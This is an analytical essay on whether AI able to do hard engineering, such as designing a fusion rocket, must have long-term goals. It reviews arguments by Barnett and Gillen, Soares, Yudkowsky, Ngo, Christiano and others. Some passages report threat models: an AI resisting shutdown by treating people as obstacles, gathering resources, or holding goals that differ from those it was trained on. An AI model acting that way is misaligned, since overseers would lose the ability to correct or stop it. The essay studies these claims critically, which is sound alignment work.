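# Must transformative AI pursue long-term goals? The question and its place in AI risk

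## What the question asks

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating scientific research and engineering. Some researchers argue that any system able to do such work must choose its actions for their long-run results. They add that such a system would be dangerous by default, since almost any long-run goal gives it reason to gather resources and stay switched on. Others think systems with no lasting goals of their own could do the same work.

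Take an AI that a company has told to design and build a fusion rocket, a spacecraft engine that runs on nuclear fusion. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, use this case, and their rocket designer works much as a human one would. It has an idea, models the parts nobody understands yet, and revises the design when the data come in. It has to deal with a steel producer, test the steel, and renegotiate or switch suppliers if the steel is bad. Such a system must obviously be good at getting rockets built. Must it also care about the rocket? And if it does, must it care about anything beyond the job, such as what becomes of itself afterwards, or of the world in fifty years? ("Care" implies no feelings here. A system cares about an outcome if it picks its actions according to whether they lead there.)

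The rocket is a hard task in Barnett and Gillen's sense. People can define it only by its outcome, a tiny share of the possible courses of action would succeed, and the obstacles are varied and new. They have in mind tasks on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Baking a cake from exact instructions is not a hard task, though baking one without being told the steps is a little closer. They call an AI powerful if it can do hard tasks on its own, which is close to a working test for transformative AI. By their arithmetic, an AI that made human research thirty times faster would be doing 97% of the work.

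The answer also depends on how a system acquires its abilities. Imitation learning trains a system to predict and reproduce what people do, such as the next line an engineer would write in a design document. Reinforcement learning lets the system act and then strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, such as designing a simulated engine that keeps its plasma hot. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, distinguishes the two by asking why a system produced some skilful output. An imitation learner produced it because a person would have produced something like it in similar circumstances, while a reinforcement learner produced it as part of a plan, which it follows because of its history of rewards.

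Language models are trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Byrnes guessed at how much each contributes, using the partly invented example of a difficult mathematical proof. The probability of producing the proof might be one in 10⁵⁰ for an untrained network, 0.1% after imitation learning, and 30% after reinforcement learning. On those numbers, imitation learning multiplies the probability by 10⁴⁷ and reinforcement learning by 300. Byrnes was describing the models of mid-2025, and he warned that this description might stop being accurate if reinforcement learning grew enough.

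### Outcomes and constraints

In this debate, a consequentialist is a system that chooses its actions for the outcomes they lead to. In moral philosophy, consequentialism is the theory that an act's outcomes make it right or wrong, but calling an AI consequentialist only describes how it behaves. The outcomes it pursues could be anything, such as making more paperclips. According to Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment, such a system predicts what different actions would lead to, ranks those outcomes, searches for actions whose predicted outcomes rank high, and outputs those actions. People do this when they go to the airport to get to Oxford. A chess program that searches many moves ahead does it too, but only within chess.

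Barnett and Gillen give the idea a mathematical form and set a constraint on behaviour beside it as the contrasting case. Both of their formulas use mutual information (MI), which measures how far learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Let A stand for the system's early actions, E for the state of the world during that early period, and S for the state of the world over a short stretch later on. Let g record whether the system achieved its goal. The goal is an outcome goal if

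MI(A ; g | S) ≤ ε

where the bar means "once you know" and ε is some small number. Once you know the later state, the early actions tell you almost nothing more about success. For a constraint, let c record whether the system kept to it. The condition is now

MI(S ; c | A, E) ≤ ε

Once you know what the system did and the circumstances at the time, knowing the later state barely helps you judge whether it complied.

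A delivery shows how the formulas work. A van takes a parcel to a harbour by eleven, and a ferry carries it to an island. The goal is for the parcel to be on a doorstep there at noon, and the constraint is that the van never exceeds the speed limit. Seeing the doorstep at noon is enough to tell whether the delivery succeeded. The van's route and speed add zero bits, so the first condition holds for the delivery. Checking whether the van kept to the speed limit requires its driving record and the signs along the road. Once those are known, the doorstep adds zero bits, so the second condition holds for the speed limit.

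The speed limit and the delivery each fail the other's test. Suppose that half of all vans speed, but every van catches the ferry anyway, so speeding only means a longer wait at the dock. Checking the doorstep then gives you no information about whether a van sped, while its driving record gives you one full bit. So the speed limit fails the test for an outcome goal. Suppose also that fog, which nobody can foresee at eleven, stops one ferry in ten. Even with the van's whole record, you still have about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the delivery, which checking the doorstep removes. So the delivery fails the test for a constraint.

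The example also shows that the formulas need a specified observer and a limited S. If ferries never failed, the van's record would settle everything by eleven, and the delivery would meet both conditions. The two conditions give different results only when the observer can't fully predict what will happen, so it matters who the observer is. Barnett and Gillen suggest an outside observer with an approximate model of the AI. If S included the speeding fine in the driver's pocket, the observer could infer the speeding from the later state, and the speed limit would start to look like an outcome goal. Barnett and Gillen therefore note that the definition works better if S covers only the facts that matter to the goal.

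Most real instructions combine a desired outcome with constraints on how to reach it. In chess, the goal is checkmate and the rules limit the moves. The company presumably wants its rocket built without fraud. A system can therefore be more or less consequentialist, and Barnett and Gillen claim only that a system able to do hard tasks would be approximately consequentialist.

Neither formula specifies how much later S has to be, so it could be at noon today or in the year 2100. Yet people often say "consequentialist" when they mean a case where S is far in the future. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, defines a preference over future states as one about the world after a course of action is over, "or more centrally, long after". All other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens during the course of action. Switching between the broad and long-range senses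 of "consequentialist" causes much confusion, which the term "long-term consequentialist" avoids. It means a system whose choices depend mainly on the state of the world long after it acts.

### Behaviour and inner process

Barnett and Gillen define a consequentialist AI by its behaviour, as a program whose actions cause particular outcomes across many different scenarios. Arbital's list of predicting, ranking and searching describes an internal process. In people, the behaviour and the process usually occur together, but one can occur without the other.

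Natural selection has produced spiders whose webs catch prey as if somebody had planned it, without any mind or forecast. A program that learns to play Pong by reinforcement may have no model of what happens if it moves the paddle. It repeats moves that used to win. Arbital calls such systems pseudoconsequentialist, and their lack of foresight shows when their surroundings change. When people started using birth control, human DNA did not immediately adapt, because natural selection had shaped it for the old environment without predicting the new one.

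Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued over this in a long online conversation in September 2021. Ngo wanted to know why Yudkowsky expected very capable AI to pursue outcomes. Yudkowsky replied that a human put in different environments gets food in each, so something inside the human must in effect be searching for movements that end in food. Cats were a harder case. Yudkowsky suggested that when a cat misses a mouse, small changes occur all over its brain, and its next pounce may draw on those changes without any obvious search. He warned that someone who inspected the cat's neurons one by one for consequentialism could fail to find it, even though the whole cat plainly catches mice.

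In the comments beneath the dialogue, a reader proposed separate names. An "outcome pump" is anything that reliably brings about some narrow outcome from many starting points, as judged by an observer. A "consequentialist", in the reader's stricter sense, has done forecasting and selecting somewhere in its structure or history. Any competent consequentialist is an outcome pump. The contested claim is the converse, that every outcome pump is a consequentialist. The reader offered fires and black holes as counterexamples, since both reliably end in the same state. But nobody can redirect a fire to a different outcome, so the claim might still hold for systems that people can redirect. Yudkowsky replied that one should set the stricter notion aside for the moment and discuss powerful outcome pumps, understanding the work before the engines that do it.

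That advice is sound for some purposes. If a system gets its rocket built whatever stands in the way, it is a problem for anyone in its way, and it hardly matters to them whether it made forecasts. But how the system works internally matters for predicting what it will do in conditions that nobody has tried. A Pong player that replays old moves and one that looks ahead can play identical games, but they may play differently once someone changes the paddle.

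It is hard to find out which engine is present, since behaviour alone does not even determine what the goal is. Byrnes discusses a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. This is self-defeating if the customer cares about which pizza to eat, but not if the customer enjoys making the waiter run. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same difficulty for AI. A system with bad goals may still behave helpfully because helpfulness serves those goals, so success on tasks becomes a weaker sign of good goals as systems improve.

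Detecting goal-directedness from a model's internal activity is also difficult. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes an attempt to train classifiers to do this, in which systems counted as goal-directed if they had been trained with sparse rewards. The paper objects that this criterion assumes what the classifiers were supposed to find out, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong in practice, because an experimenter can still name an outcome, vary the obstacles and instructions, and record whether the system keeps pursuing that outcome. Such a test supports a claim about behaviour across the conditions tested, but is weaker evidence about the mechanism that produces it.

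### Four claims in one

"The rocket builder must be a long-term consequentialist" packs together four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. It can produce plans that work. Given a situation and a goal, it outputs steps that would lead from one to the other.
2. It pursues the outcome of its task. It acts to get the rocket built because the company asked for a rocket, and it drops the goal when the job ends. This is a task goal.
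3. It has standing goals, meaning outcomes it pursues across tasks, whether or not anyone asked.
4. Its standing goals reach far into the future, and they dominate its choices.

Ngo tried to separate making plans from pursuing goals. He described a planner that receives a description of a hypothetical situation and outputs a plan for it. The plan would achieve something if anyone carried it out, but the planner is not trying to achieve anything in its actual situation. Yudkowsky agreed that one could coherently describe such a system and that it might be noticeably less dangerous. But he replied that training might well not produce it, and that giving the planner the real world as its "hypothetical" would produce the dangerous system without any internal change. He is right that the two systems differ little. However, someone still has to give the planner that input, read the plan and carry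 it out, and people can refuse at each of these steps, though they may not be able to recognize a bad plan.

Barnett and Gillen are most careful about the step from a task goal to a standing goal. They accept that an agent could want to solve one problem and, once it had done so, want nothing else, but they doubt that developers can arrange this. They expect a trained system's goals to have many components, some ambitious and some not, and think it unlikely that all of them would stop driving its behavior once the task was done. This is a claim about how messy training is, and someone could reject it while accepting everything they say about hard tasks.

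A standing goal can be harmless and short-term. A household robot that always keeps the kitchen clean has a standing goal about the next few hours. An engineering AI that tends to choose plans that give it more computing power, on every job and without being asked, has a more worrying one. A task goal can also concern the distant future. For example, the company might ask for a rocket that still flies in 2080. How long a system keeps a goal is therefore separate from how far ahead the goal's outcome lies, and only the fourth claim requires both a lasting goal and a distant outcome.

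People who write standards for AI have arrived at a similar scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify and test AI agents, reproduces one that Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical writing about intent. A system scores 0 for purpose if it only reacts and represents no goal, and 4 if it sustains "endogenous, self-directed agency across contexts", which is roughly a standing goal. Commitment over time is a separate dimension, alongside purpose, foresight, volition and coherence.

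### Goal horizon and task horizon

Arguments about long-term AI involve two lengths of time, one describing a system's aims and the other its abilities. The goal horizon is how far into the future an outcome can be and still matter to the system's choices. The task horizon is the length of task the system can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need.

One can easily imagine a system with a long goal horizon and a short task horizon, or the reverse. A weak chatbot could, by an accident of training, prefer whatever answers it expected to make the year 2100 better, yet fail at any job that would take a person more than ten minutes. Its goal horizon would be decades and its task horizon minutes. Conversely, an engineering system might complete month-long projects while choosing each day's work only to satisfy that evening's review, which would give it a task horizon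 of a month and a goal horizon of a day. Whether such a system could exist is still disputed, but the description contains no contradiction. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo gave the smaller, everyday example of writing a poem. He may plan only a few words ahead, yet a long poem can end up highly polished as a whole.

A measured increase in task horizons does not by itself show that goal horizons are increasing. That inference also needs a reason why long tasks require long-term goals.

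### What "must" means

The claim that a rocket-building AI must have long-term goals may mean that no possible machine could build a rocket without them. It may also mean that current training methods, if developed far enough to produce an AI that can build rockets, will give it such goals. The second claim can be true even if the first is false, and most of the serious argument is about the second.

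When Ngo tried to restate Yudkowsky's position, Yudkowsky replied that much of his concern was with what happens first, and "not about what can be done in principle". With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he said, you could write a superintelligence that thinks two plus two is five. Barnett and Gillen likewise say that many of their claims are that an AI is unlikely to have the property we want, given how people made it and what it can do, not that such an AI is impossible. Nate Soares, who moderated the dialogue, similarly said the likely crux was whether AI systems strong enough to change the world's course decisively would, by default and without significant technical work on alignment, use their outputs to optimise the future. Ngo accepted that as a crux for AI that does alignment research, and perhaps for some other uses, but not for all of them.

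The two readings call for different evidence. One working design, however expensive, would refute the claim about all possible machines. The claim about training depends on what trained systems do, and it could be true of one generation of methods but not the next. It also leaves room for developers to influence the result deliberately. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a late 2025 essay, Carlsmith grants that a system optimising extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term values would leave a world roughly worthless to people. He thinks developers should mostly avoid building systems with such motives, and should aim for systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to go rogue. Motives of this second kind are about actions, so they are closer to the speed limit example than to the parcel example.

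If only the weaker claims hold, a company could get its rocket from a system that has no further goals once the rocket flies, and safety would depend largely on which tasks people set and which constraints the system follows. If the strongest claim holds, every AI able to do the work will have its own goals for the distant future, and much will depend on whether people notice those goals while they can still stop the AI.

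## The argument that hard engineering requires pursuing outcomes

The argument that a rocket builder must pursue outcomes starts from the work it has to do. People can say what a fusion rocket should do long before anyone knows how to build one, and several writers have tried to get from that fact to a conclusion about whatever builds it. Their versions are easiest to test as five premises:

1. People can specify the most valuable engineering and science only by its outcome.
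2. The obstacles on the way are new and varied.
3. Nobody can work out all the responses in advance.
4. So the system has to find responses on the spot, by checking them against the outcome.
5. A system that does this over many obstacles will also do it over new ones.

If all five hold, then anything that reliably gets rockets built will behave as though it is after the rocket.

Nate Soares put the argument in its shortest form in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), where he claimed that AI's weakness at long tasks and its apparent lack of desires were more or less the same fact. He argued that plans keep meeting unexpected obstacles, so a system that reaches a difficult target must deal with each obstacle and then return to pursuing the same target. A system that drifted off after every surprise would succeed only by luck. Soares calls this persistence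 "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, which means judging it by outward behaviour. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so if it got rid of some oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and found itself a power socket. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and Soares sees a little of it in any chess program that wins whatever moves its opponent makes.

Soares admits that the connection between being good at long projects and wanting outcomes seems almost tautological to him, and it nearly is. If wanting an outcome just means getting back on course for it after each setback, and long projects consist largely of setbacks, then whatever is good at long projects wants outcomes by definition. This makes the connection hard to deny, but it also means that "want" describes nothing beyond that behaviour, and critics have disputed how much follows. In 2023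 Soares thought that the ability without the wanting would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising. *Resources for Chapter 3*, an online supplement to the book he and Yudkowsky published in 2025, makes the milder claim that building AIs able to do impressive enough things will tend to make them want things.

### Specifying the work

Barnett and Gillen point out that nobody can list the steps to curing cancer, although anyone can state a test for success, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. They think the same is true of new science generally, because the later steps depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. For the same reason, a project can't simply hire more workers and do all the steps at once.

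The argument's examples of obstacles are deliberately varied. An AI writing extremely fast code may have to track down strange hardware faults, or experiment with how a graphics processor caches its data. An AI mathematician may have to invent a notation, like the Feynman diagrams physicists use, before people can follow its results. Money, skill or other people's labour can run short at different times, and each shortage needs a different workaround.

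These first two premises seem right about large projects as a whole, but less obviously right about most of the hours spent on one. For example, someone machining a bracket to a drawing has a fairly complete list of steps. Barnett and Gillen accept that some economically useful work, such as writing simple code, isn't hard in their sense, and that an AI could do it and be safe. So the argument applies to the remaining work, which people can't specify step by step, such as producing the drawing.

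### Working out the responses in advance

During the 2021 dialogue, Ngo suggested that following rules might be as natural for a mind as pursuing outcomes. Yudkowsky asked why, then, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. A hunter-gatherer can have a simple goal, such as dinner, and work out the complicated behaviour as the terrain demands, while the book has to contain that behaviour already. People write regulations, he said, because they don't trust a bureaucrat to reason honestly toward a goal, so they do the reasoning themselves and hand over the results. To do as well as a mind that observes and thinks, the book would need a vast number of rules for what to do in response to different observations. Ngo agreed with this point but still saw no reason why a mind's highest-level aims had to be outcomes rather than something like obedience.

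How vast is vast? That depends on how much the obstacles affect one another. Suppose a project has twenty obstacles, each of which can take ten forms. If the right response to an obstacle depends only on its own form, a designer has to store 20 × 10 = 200 responses. Now suppose it also depends on the form of every earlier obstacle. There are ten cases for the first obstacle, a hundred for the second, a thousand for the third, and 10²⁰ for the last. A machine that worked out a billion cases a second would need more than 3,000 years. There is plenty of room between those extremes:

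| What the right response depends on | Responses to store |
|---|---|
| The obstacle's own form | 200 |
| Its form and that of the obstacle just before it | 1,910 |
| Its form and everything earlier in the same group of four | 55,550 |
| Its form and everything earlier in the project | about 1.1 × 10²⁰ |

A system that thinks on the spot meets only one form of each obstacle, so it has to work out only twenty responses per project, whichever row applies. Barnett and Gillen argue along these lines that waiting for the obstacle uses far less computing power than preparing for every possible one. But their conclusion depends on the row. If each response takes an hour of thought, preparing the 200 stored responses takes as long as thinking on the spot for ten projects, and reusing them takes no further thought. A company that builds the same sort of thing every month should store them. In the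 third row, storing responses starts to save thought only after about 2,800 projects, and in the last row it never does.

Barnett and Gillen's second argument concerns new obstacles and doesn't depend on efficiency. If an obstacle takes a form nobody anticipated, there will be no stored response to it. A system that has stored its target outcome can at least try to understand the obstacle and find a way past it.

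AI researchers debated much the same question in 1989. Some had proposed robots that would look up their situation in a table and take the action listed there. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, replied that the tables would be too big. A robot with n yes-or-no sensors can find itself in 2ⁿ situations. Even if a table only answers "act" or "don't act" in each one, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different tables. There are far fewer small circuits than tables, so most tables need a large circuit. By Ginsberg's formula, a typical table for twenty sensors needs about 31,000 logic gates, and one for forty sensors needs about 15 billion.

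He gives the example of a man trying to stack two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first one. The man patiently puts it back at first, but after a while he might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. His choice may depend on where the baby is and whether it is his, since it is easier to discipline your own child. It is hard to imagine anyone having entered all these circumstances and responses in a table beforehand.

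Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, answered that Ginsberg had counted arbitrary tables, and that useful ones are not arbitrary. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Ginsberg's challenge was to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a task with more than 362,880 situations to plan for. Chapman spent a day writing a program that copies any stack it sees, and ran it on 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. It acted correctly in every one, and its central circuit had 152 gates. The program keeps a few markers on the picture, for example on the block to copy next and on a loose block with the same letter. If other blocks are in the way, it moves them to the table without checking what they are. Because it ignores differences that don't matter, it has only a handful of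 cases to handle instead of an enormous number.

The 10²⁰ in the last row is therefore an upper limit on the number of rules, since the table counts situations and one rule can cover many of them. Chapman's program shows that many situations don't necessarily require many rules. It is less useful against the claim about rockets, because Chapman already knew how to stack blocks. He reasoned about outcomes himself and put the results into 152 gates, just as someone writing a regulation puts them into rules. Nobody yet understands fusion rockets well enough to do that. Chapman also conceded that Pengi, an earlier program he had built on the same principles, could not recognize some kinds of novel situation.

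Ginsberg also conceded that it might well be practical to plan for every reasonably likely contingency, and perhaps for the vaguely likely ones. For anything less likely, he said, an agent must either think again when it happens or work within whatever limits its designers built in.

In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Jonsson and Bäckström formally answered part of this dispute. They showed that, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false, some planning problems have no stored plan that is small, quick to consult, and certain to reach the goal whenever it is reachable. Small and quick mean that size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Giving up either smallness or speed makes the task easy. A huge decision tree is quick to consult, and a small program with unlimited time can plan afresh before every step.

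The proof uses a logic puzzle with a row of switches and a list of conditions. You can set each switch only once, to on or off, and each condition needs at least one of its switches in the right position. Setting a switch meets some conditions and may make others impossible to meet, so an early choice that looks fine can ruin a later one. But the theorem applies to every small, fast mechanism, including a planner that works out its choices on the spot under a deadline. It shows that any system without either an enormous store of information or a lot of thinking time will fail on some problems.

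The classic discussion of how much the parts of a real engineering project interact is Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon imagined two watchmakers building watches of a thousand parts. Whenever the phone rings, the first has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. The second builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of those, and so on, so he has to redo only a few parts after a call. If there's a one in a hundred chance of a call while either man is adding a part, the first finishes 44 watches per million attempts. Simon estimated that the first takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as the second.

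*The Architecture of Complexity* also describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. That makes 10²⁰ combinations, by coincidence the same number as above. But if a defect makes each dial click at its correct setting, a burglar needs about 500 tries. Simon thought that most complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning their parts interact weakly but not negligibly. That would put most engineering somewhere in the middle rows of the table.

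If the steel for a first fusion rocket turns out softer than expected, the walls must be thicker, which makes the ship heavier. The engine then has to push harder, which may require a different steel. Engineers limit these knock-on effects by fixing in advance how the parts must fit together, and people might divide an AI's work in the same way. But they need experience with similar projects to know where to divide it. The claim that nobody can work out every response in advance is therefore strong for the first rocket of its kind but rather weak by the fiftieth.

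### Checking responses against the outcome

Thinking on the spot isn't much use if the system only tries things at random. If a safe doesn't click to guide him, a burglar gains nothing by waiting until he sees it to start guessing the combination. The system needs some way to identify which responses lead toward the rocket before it has tried them all.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) examines agents built on language models that pick each step by how good it looks at the time. Such agents make early commitments they can't undo, and the damage accumulates over a long task. The paper also proves that there are environments in which every strategy of this kind fails, while looking just one step ahead succeeds. Keeping several candidate paths open doesn't solve the problem if the agent still scores each step in the same short-sighted way. The agent needs to evaluate where a step leads,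 use that evaluation when choosing the step, and avoid committing itself too far ahead. An engineer makes the same mistake by choosing the lightest fuel tank without checking whether any pump fits it.

This is good support for the fourth premise, that the system must check its responses against the outcome. The proof shows that some environments contain traps, not how often they occur, but irreversible early choices are common in engineering. The proof also involves only one step of lookahead, so it gives no reason to expect an interest in the distant future.

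A more general theorem comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. Their agents receive a goal made up of sub-goals, for example to reach one state of the world and then another. The number of sub-goals, n, is the goal's depth. The failure rate, δ, measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best one could. Now take any agent that keeps within some failure rate on every goal up to depth n. Let P be the probability that a particular action takes the world from one given state to another. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can estimate P purely from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

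√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an action that works half the time and an optimal agent, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal one reveals the probability to within 0.1 at depth 501.

Richens and colleagues' method is to offer the agent a choice between goals. For example, a maintenance robot might be told either to repair a machine or to find an engineer and report the fault. If a competent robot chooses the repair, then the repair probably had the better chance of success. With enough well-chosen either-or goals, an observer can work out the probability of each step. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can learn anything about these probabilities from the choices of agents that are good only at immediate results.

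So an agent that is competent at goals with many steps contains the information needed to predict the effects of its actions. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to compare plans. Training might have turned the predictions into habits, like those of the cat that pounces better after a miss. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other, but an agent can't undo an engine explosion on a test stand. The goals come from outside the agent, so the theorem leaves open whether the agent cares about anything between one goal and the next.

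### From old obstacles to new ones

Yudkowsky defended the last premise with an analogy to driving. He said it would be very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones. The patterns that training finds for driving red cars work just as well on blue ones, so the system doesn't need to be trained on blue cars. He thought the same was true of much more varied skills. The human brain has a visual cortex but no car-design cortex, yet people can design cars. He suggested that training would tend to find such general patterns because a hard problem contains many subproblems, and a search is likely to find one set of overlapping patterns that handles them all before it finds a separate solution for each.

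The car analogy is persuasive because paint makes no difference to driving, but it can't show whether the differences between bargaining with a steel producer and modelling a plasma are just as trivial. Ngo thought such differences could be large. He argued that evolution optimised human brains very little for science, so it should be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how different they are. Neither had a way to measure the difference. The analogy also concerns only ability, and Yudkowsky allowed that one could ask for a system that is able to drive red cars and refuses to drive blue ones.

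Barnett and Gillen rely on induction instead. If an AI has overcome a hundred obstacles in pursuit of some goal, it can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for predicting from a track record when you start with no opinion, gives a rough estimate of the odds. After a hundred successes and no failures, the chance of overcoming the next obstacle is 101/102, or 99%. The chance of overcoming all of the next twenty is 83%, and all of the next hundred, 50%. A perfect record is therefore very good evidence that the AI will overcome the next obstacle, but much weaker evidence that it will complete a project with a hundred more.

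Those figures also rest on the assumption that the new obstacles resemble the old ones. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines cases where they differ. An agent can do well on one set of tasks and badly on another, and the gap may go unnoticed until a long plan relies on a rare step that the agent never learned properly. Richens and colleagues' theorem allows for such gaps, since an imperfect agent need not have learned about rare events. An AI might therefore complete years of routine engineering and then fail the one unusual test that the rocket depends on.

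Barnett and Gillen avoid this problem by assuming from the start an AI that can do hard tasks. Coping with new obstacles is then part of the assumption, so they don't have to predict it. This is legitimate, but the premise then describes any AI that does finish a fusion rocket, without giving a reason to expect that training will produce one or that an AI with a good record on other work will turn out to be one.

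### The objection from people

People are a difficult case for the argument because they do hard engineering but are only partly consequentialist. They lose interest, give up, or refuse to do things that disgust them. If people can still build atomic bombs, perhaps an AI could build a rocket without being much of a consequentialist either.

Barnett and Gillen accept this description but deny that it weakens their argument. They argue that people often give up, yet are consequentialist enough to have radically reshaped the world. An AI would only have to pursue outcomes well enough that it usually succeeds, and usually copes with new obstacles about as difficult as the old ones. It could still have flaws. For example, a walking robot might recover from a gentle poke but not from being knocked to the ground, and another system might weigh risks so badly that it accepts a series of lotteries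 that is sure to lose it money. Yudkowsky replied similarly in 2021, saying that people contain fragments of consequentialism and that what they do works only insofar as those fragments add up to a rough version of the whole.

The reply succeeds, since the argument never needed a perfect pursuer of outcomes. But it also makes it harder to conclude that a system capable of hard engineering would be dangerous. The scientists of the Manhattan Project presumably slept, took days off and sometimes thought about other things. If that much pursuit of outcomes is enough for some of the hardest engineering people have ever done, then hard engineering doesn't require a system that never gives up, and a system that sometimes gives up might do so when told to stop.

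The persistence may have come from the project as a whole, which replaced people who left, and a single AI working alone might have to supply all of it. Even then, the AI would only have to persist until the bomb or the rocket was finished.

### Which of the four claims follows

The weakest of the four earlier claims is that the system can produce plans that work. The argument supports this claim well, at least for projects whose parts interact. Whatever designs the first fusion rocket will have to find responses that nobody prepared in advance, and to do that it needs some way to tell which ones lead to a rocket.

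The second claim, that the system pursues the outcome of its task, further assumes that the system carries the project through itself. Suppose an AI only answers questions, while engineers choose what to ask, deal with the steel producer and decide when to start again. The project as a whole still adjusts to stay on track toward building the rocket, but the engineers do much of the adjusting. If the company hands all of the engineers' tasks to the AI, the second claim follows, at least as a description of how the AI behaves during the job.

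Barnett and Gillen sometimes move between the two claims without saying so. They begin by arguing that such an AI will be capable of roughly consequentialist behaviour, and end by saying that people should model it as choosing its actions to produce outcomes. But they say that the AI need not pursue outcomes by any means necessary, and that their assumptions are too weak to show that it would weigh all its options consistently, as an ideal decision-maker would.

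The third and fourth claims, about goals that last from one task to the next and reach far into the future, would need other arguments. All five premises are about getting the rocket built, so an AI whose goal ended on launch day would satisfy them all.

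## Does solving long tasks mean having long-term goals?

If an AI's goals are to outlast the job, something other than the difficulty of the job has to make them last.

A car's satnav is persistent without having lasting goals. If you miss a turn or a bridge is closed, it finds another way to the same address, and it can do this all day for any address. A taxi driver also gets around closed bridges to wherever the passenger wants to go, but on every trip the driver is trying to earn a living as well. The satnav has at most a task goal, while the driver also has a standing goal, and the two may take exactly the same route. Would a very capable AI be more like the satnav or the driver?

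Soares expects something more like the driver. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he follows his argument about obstacles with a second claim, which he admits he supports even less: the target a system keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it on or the one a user asked for. He expects it to be a mix of things that correlated with success during training, much as people want good meals and admiring friends rather than as many descendants as possible. Such a system would be very good at removing obstacles, and anyone trying to shut it down would be an obstacle.

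Hardly anyone disputes that long tasks require persistence. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) treats persistence, dexterity and adaptability as abilities that a system needs before it can manage such tasks. In its preliminary results, a simple test of adaptability had a correlation of 0.95 (1 is perfect) with agents' scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. But a system can be persistent and adaptable without having long-term goals, as a satnav is to a small degree.

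### Goals that come from the prompt

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to Soares's argument in the comments. Given a system that is good at answering the question "Which action would produce the most X?", he suggested testing whether it wants X by asking it about Y. If its advice on getting Y is just as good, it has a general skill at working out which actions lead to which outcomes, and its focus on X came from the question. If its advice about Y somehow keeps producing X, then it wants X in the sense that matters for AI risk.

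Language models could already suggest ways around obstacles to a goal given in the prompt, the text that tells a model what to do. Christiano said that people who thought these models had few desires weren't denying this. They meant that the models seemed to have no preferences about their own training and no preferences that stayed the same over time.

He thought the argument for danger used "want" in two senses. Its first premise is that an AI that completes a long project must, by definition, have wanted to complete it. Its second is that an AI that wants something will undermine the tests and safety measures in its way. Both can be true, but the second is true only of wants that people can't control, and the wants in the first include ones that people can change by typing a different instruction.

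Soares had argued elsewhere that the world is too unpredictable for a system that only answers questions. Suppose you ask one for a complete plan for a series of biology experiments. It may be useless because it finds no plan or runs out of time and memory. It may give you a plan that requires running some other reasoning system during the experiments, in which case your safety depends on that system. Or it may ask you to report each result and wait for the next instruction. It is then steering the whole project, and calling it a question-answerer only gives you a false sense of safety.

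Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher in the discussion, was happy with the last arrangement. He saw no reason why asking for the next step many times should create a desire that asking once did not. He compared such a system to an employee who thinks only about the current assignment, working for a manager who thinks about the long term. Someone pointed out that employees also want things, such as a satisfied boss. Greenblatt agreed but doubted that these desires had to be about the distant future.

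Daniel Kokotajlo, who broadly shared Soares's view, replied that an agent pursuing whatever its prompt names still wants things. Such an agent would be very safe if people could see and change its wants, he said, but Soares had claimed only that capable systems will want things, not that their wants will be hidden or uncontrollable. He thought people should settle whether capable systems will want things before arguing about whether those wants will stay visible and steerable. Kokotajlo himself worried that the written reasoning of later systems might stop showing what they really wanted. Greenblatt also expected agents to become less steerable if most of their ability came to depend on reinforcement learning, rather than on imitating people and on software people had designed around the model.

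This is a sensible way to divide the question, but it weakens Soares's conclusion. If steerable wanting counts as wanting, the link between long tasks and wanting no longer shows that people will become obstacles. An agent that wants whatever its latest instruction specifies has a reason to stop when told to, provided it hasn't already acted to keep the old instruction from being replaced.

The answer also depends on what counts as the system. A language model alone might have no goals. But if a program repeatedly prompts the model for the next step toward building a rocket and carries out each step, the combination pursues that goal for as long as the program runs. Companies have an incentive to let such combinations handle more and more obstacles on their own. One advantage of this setup is that someone wrote the goal into the program, so people can find it and delete it.

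### One goal for every task

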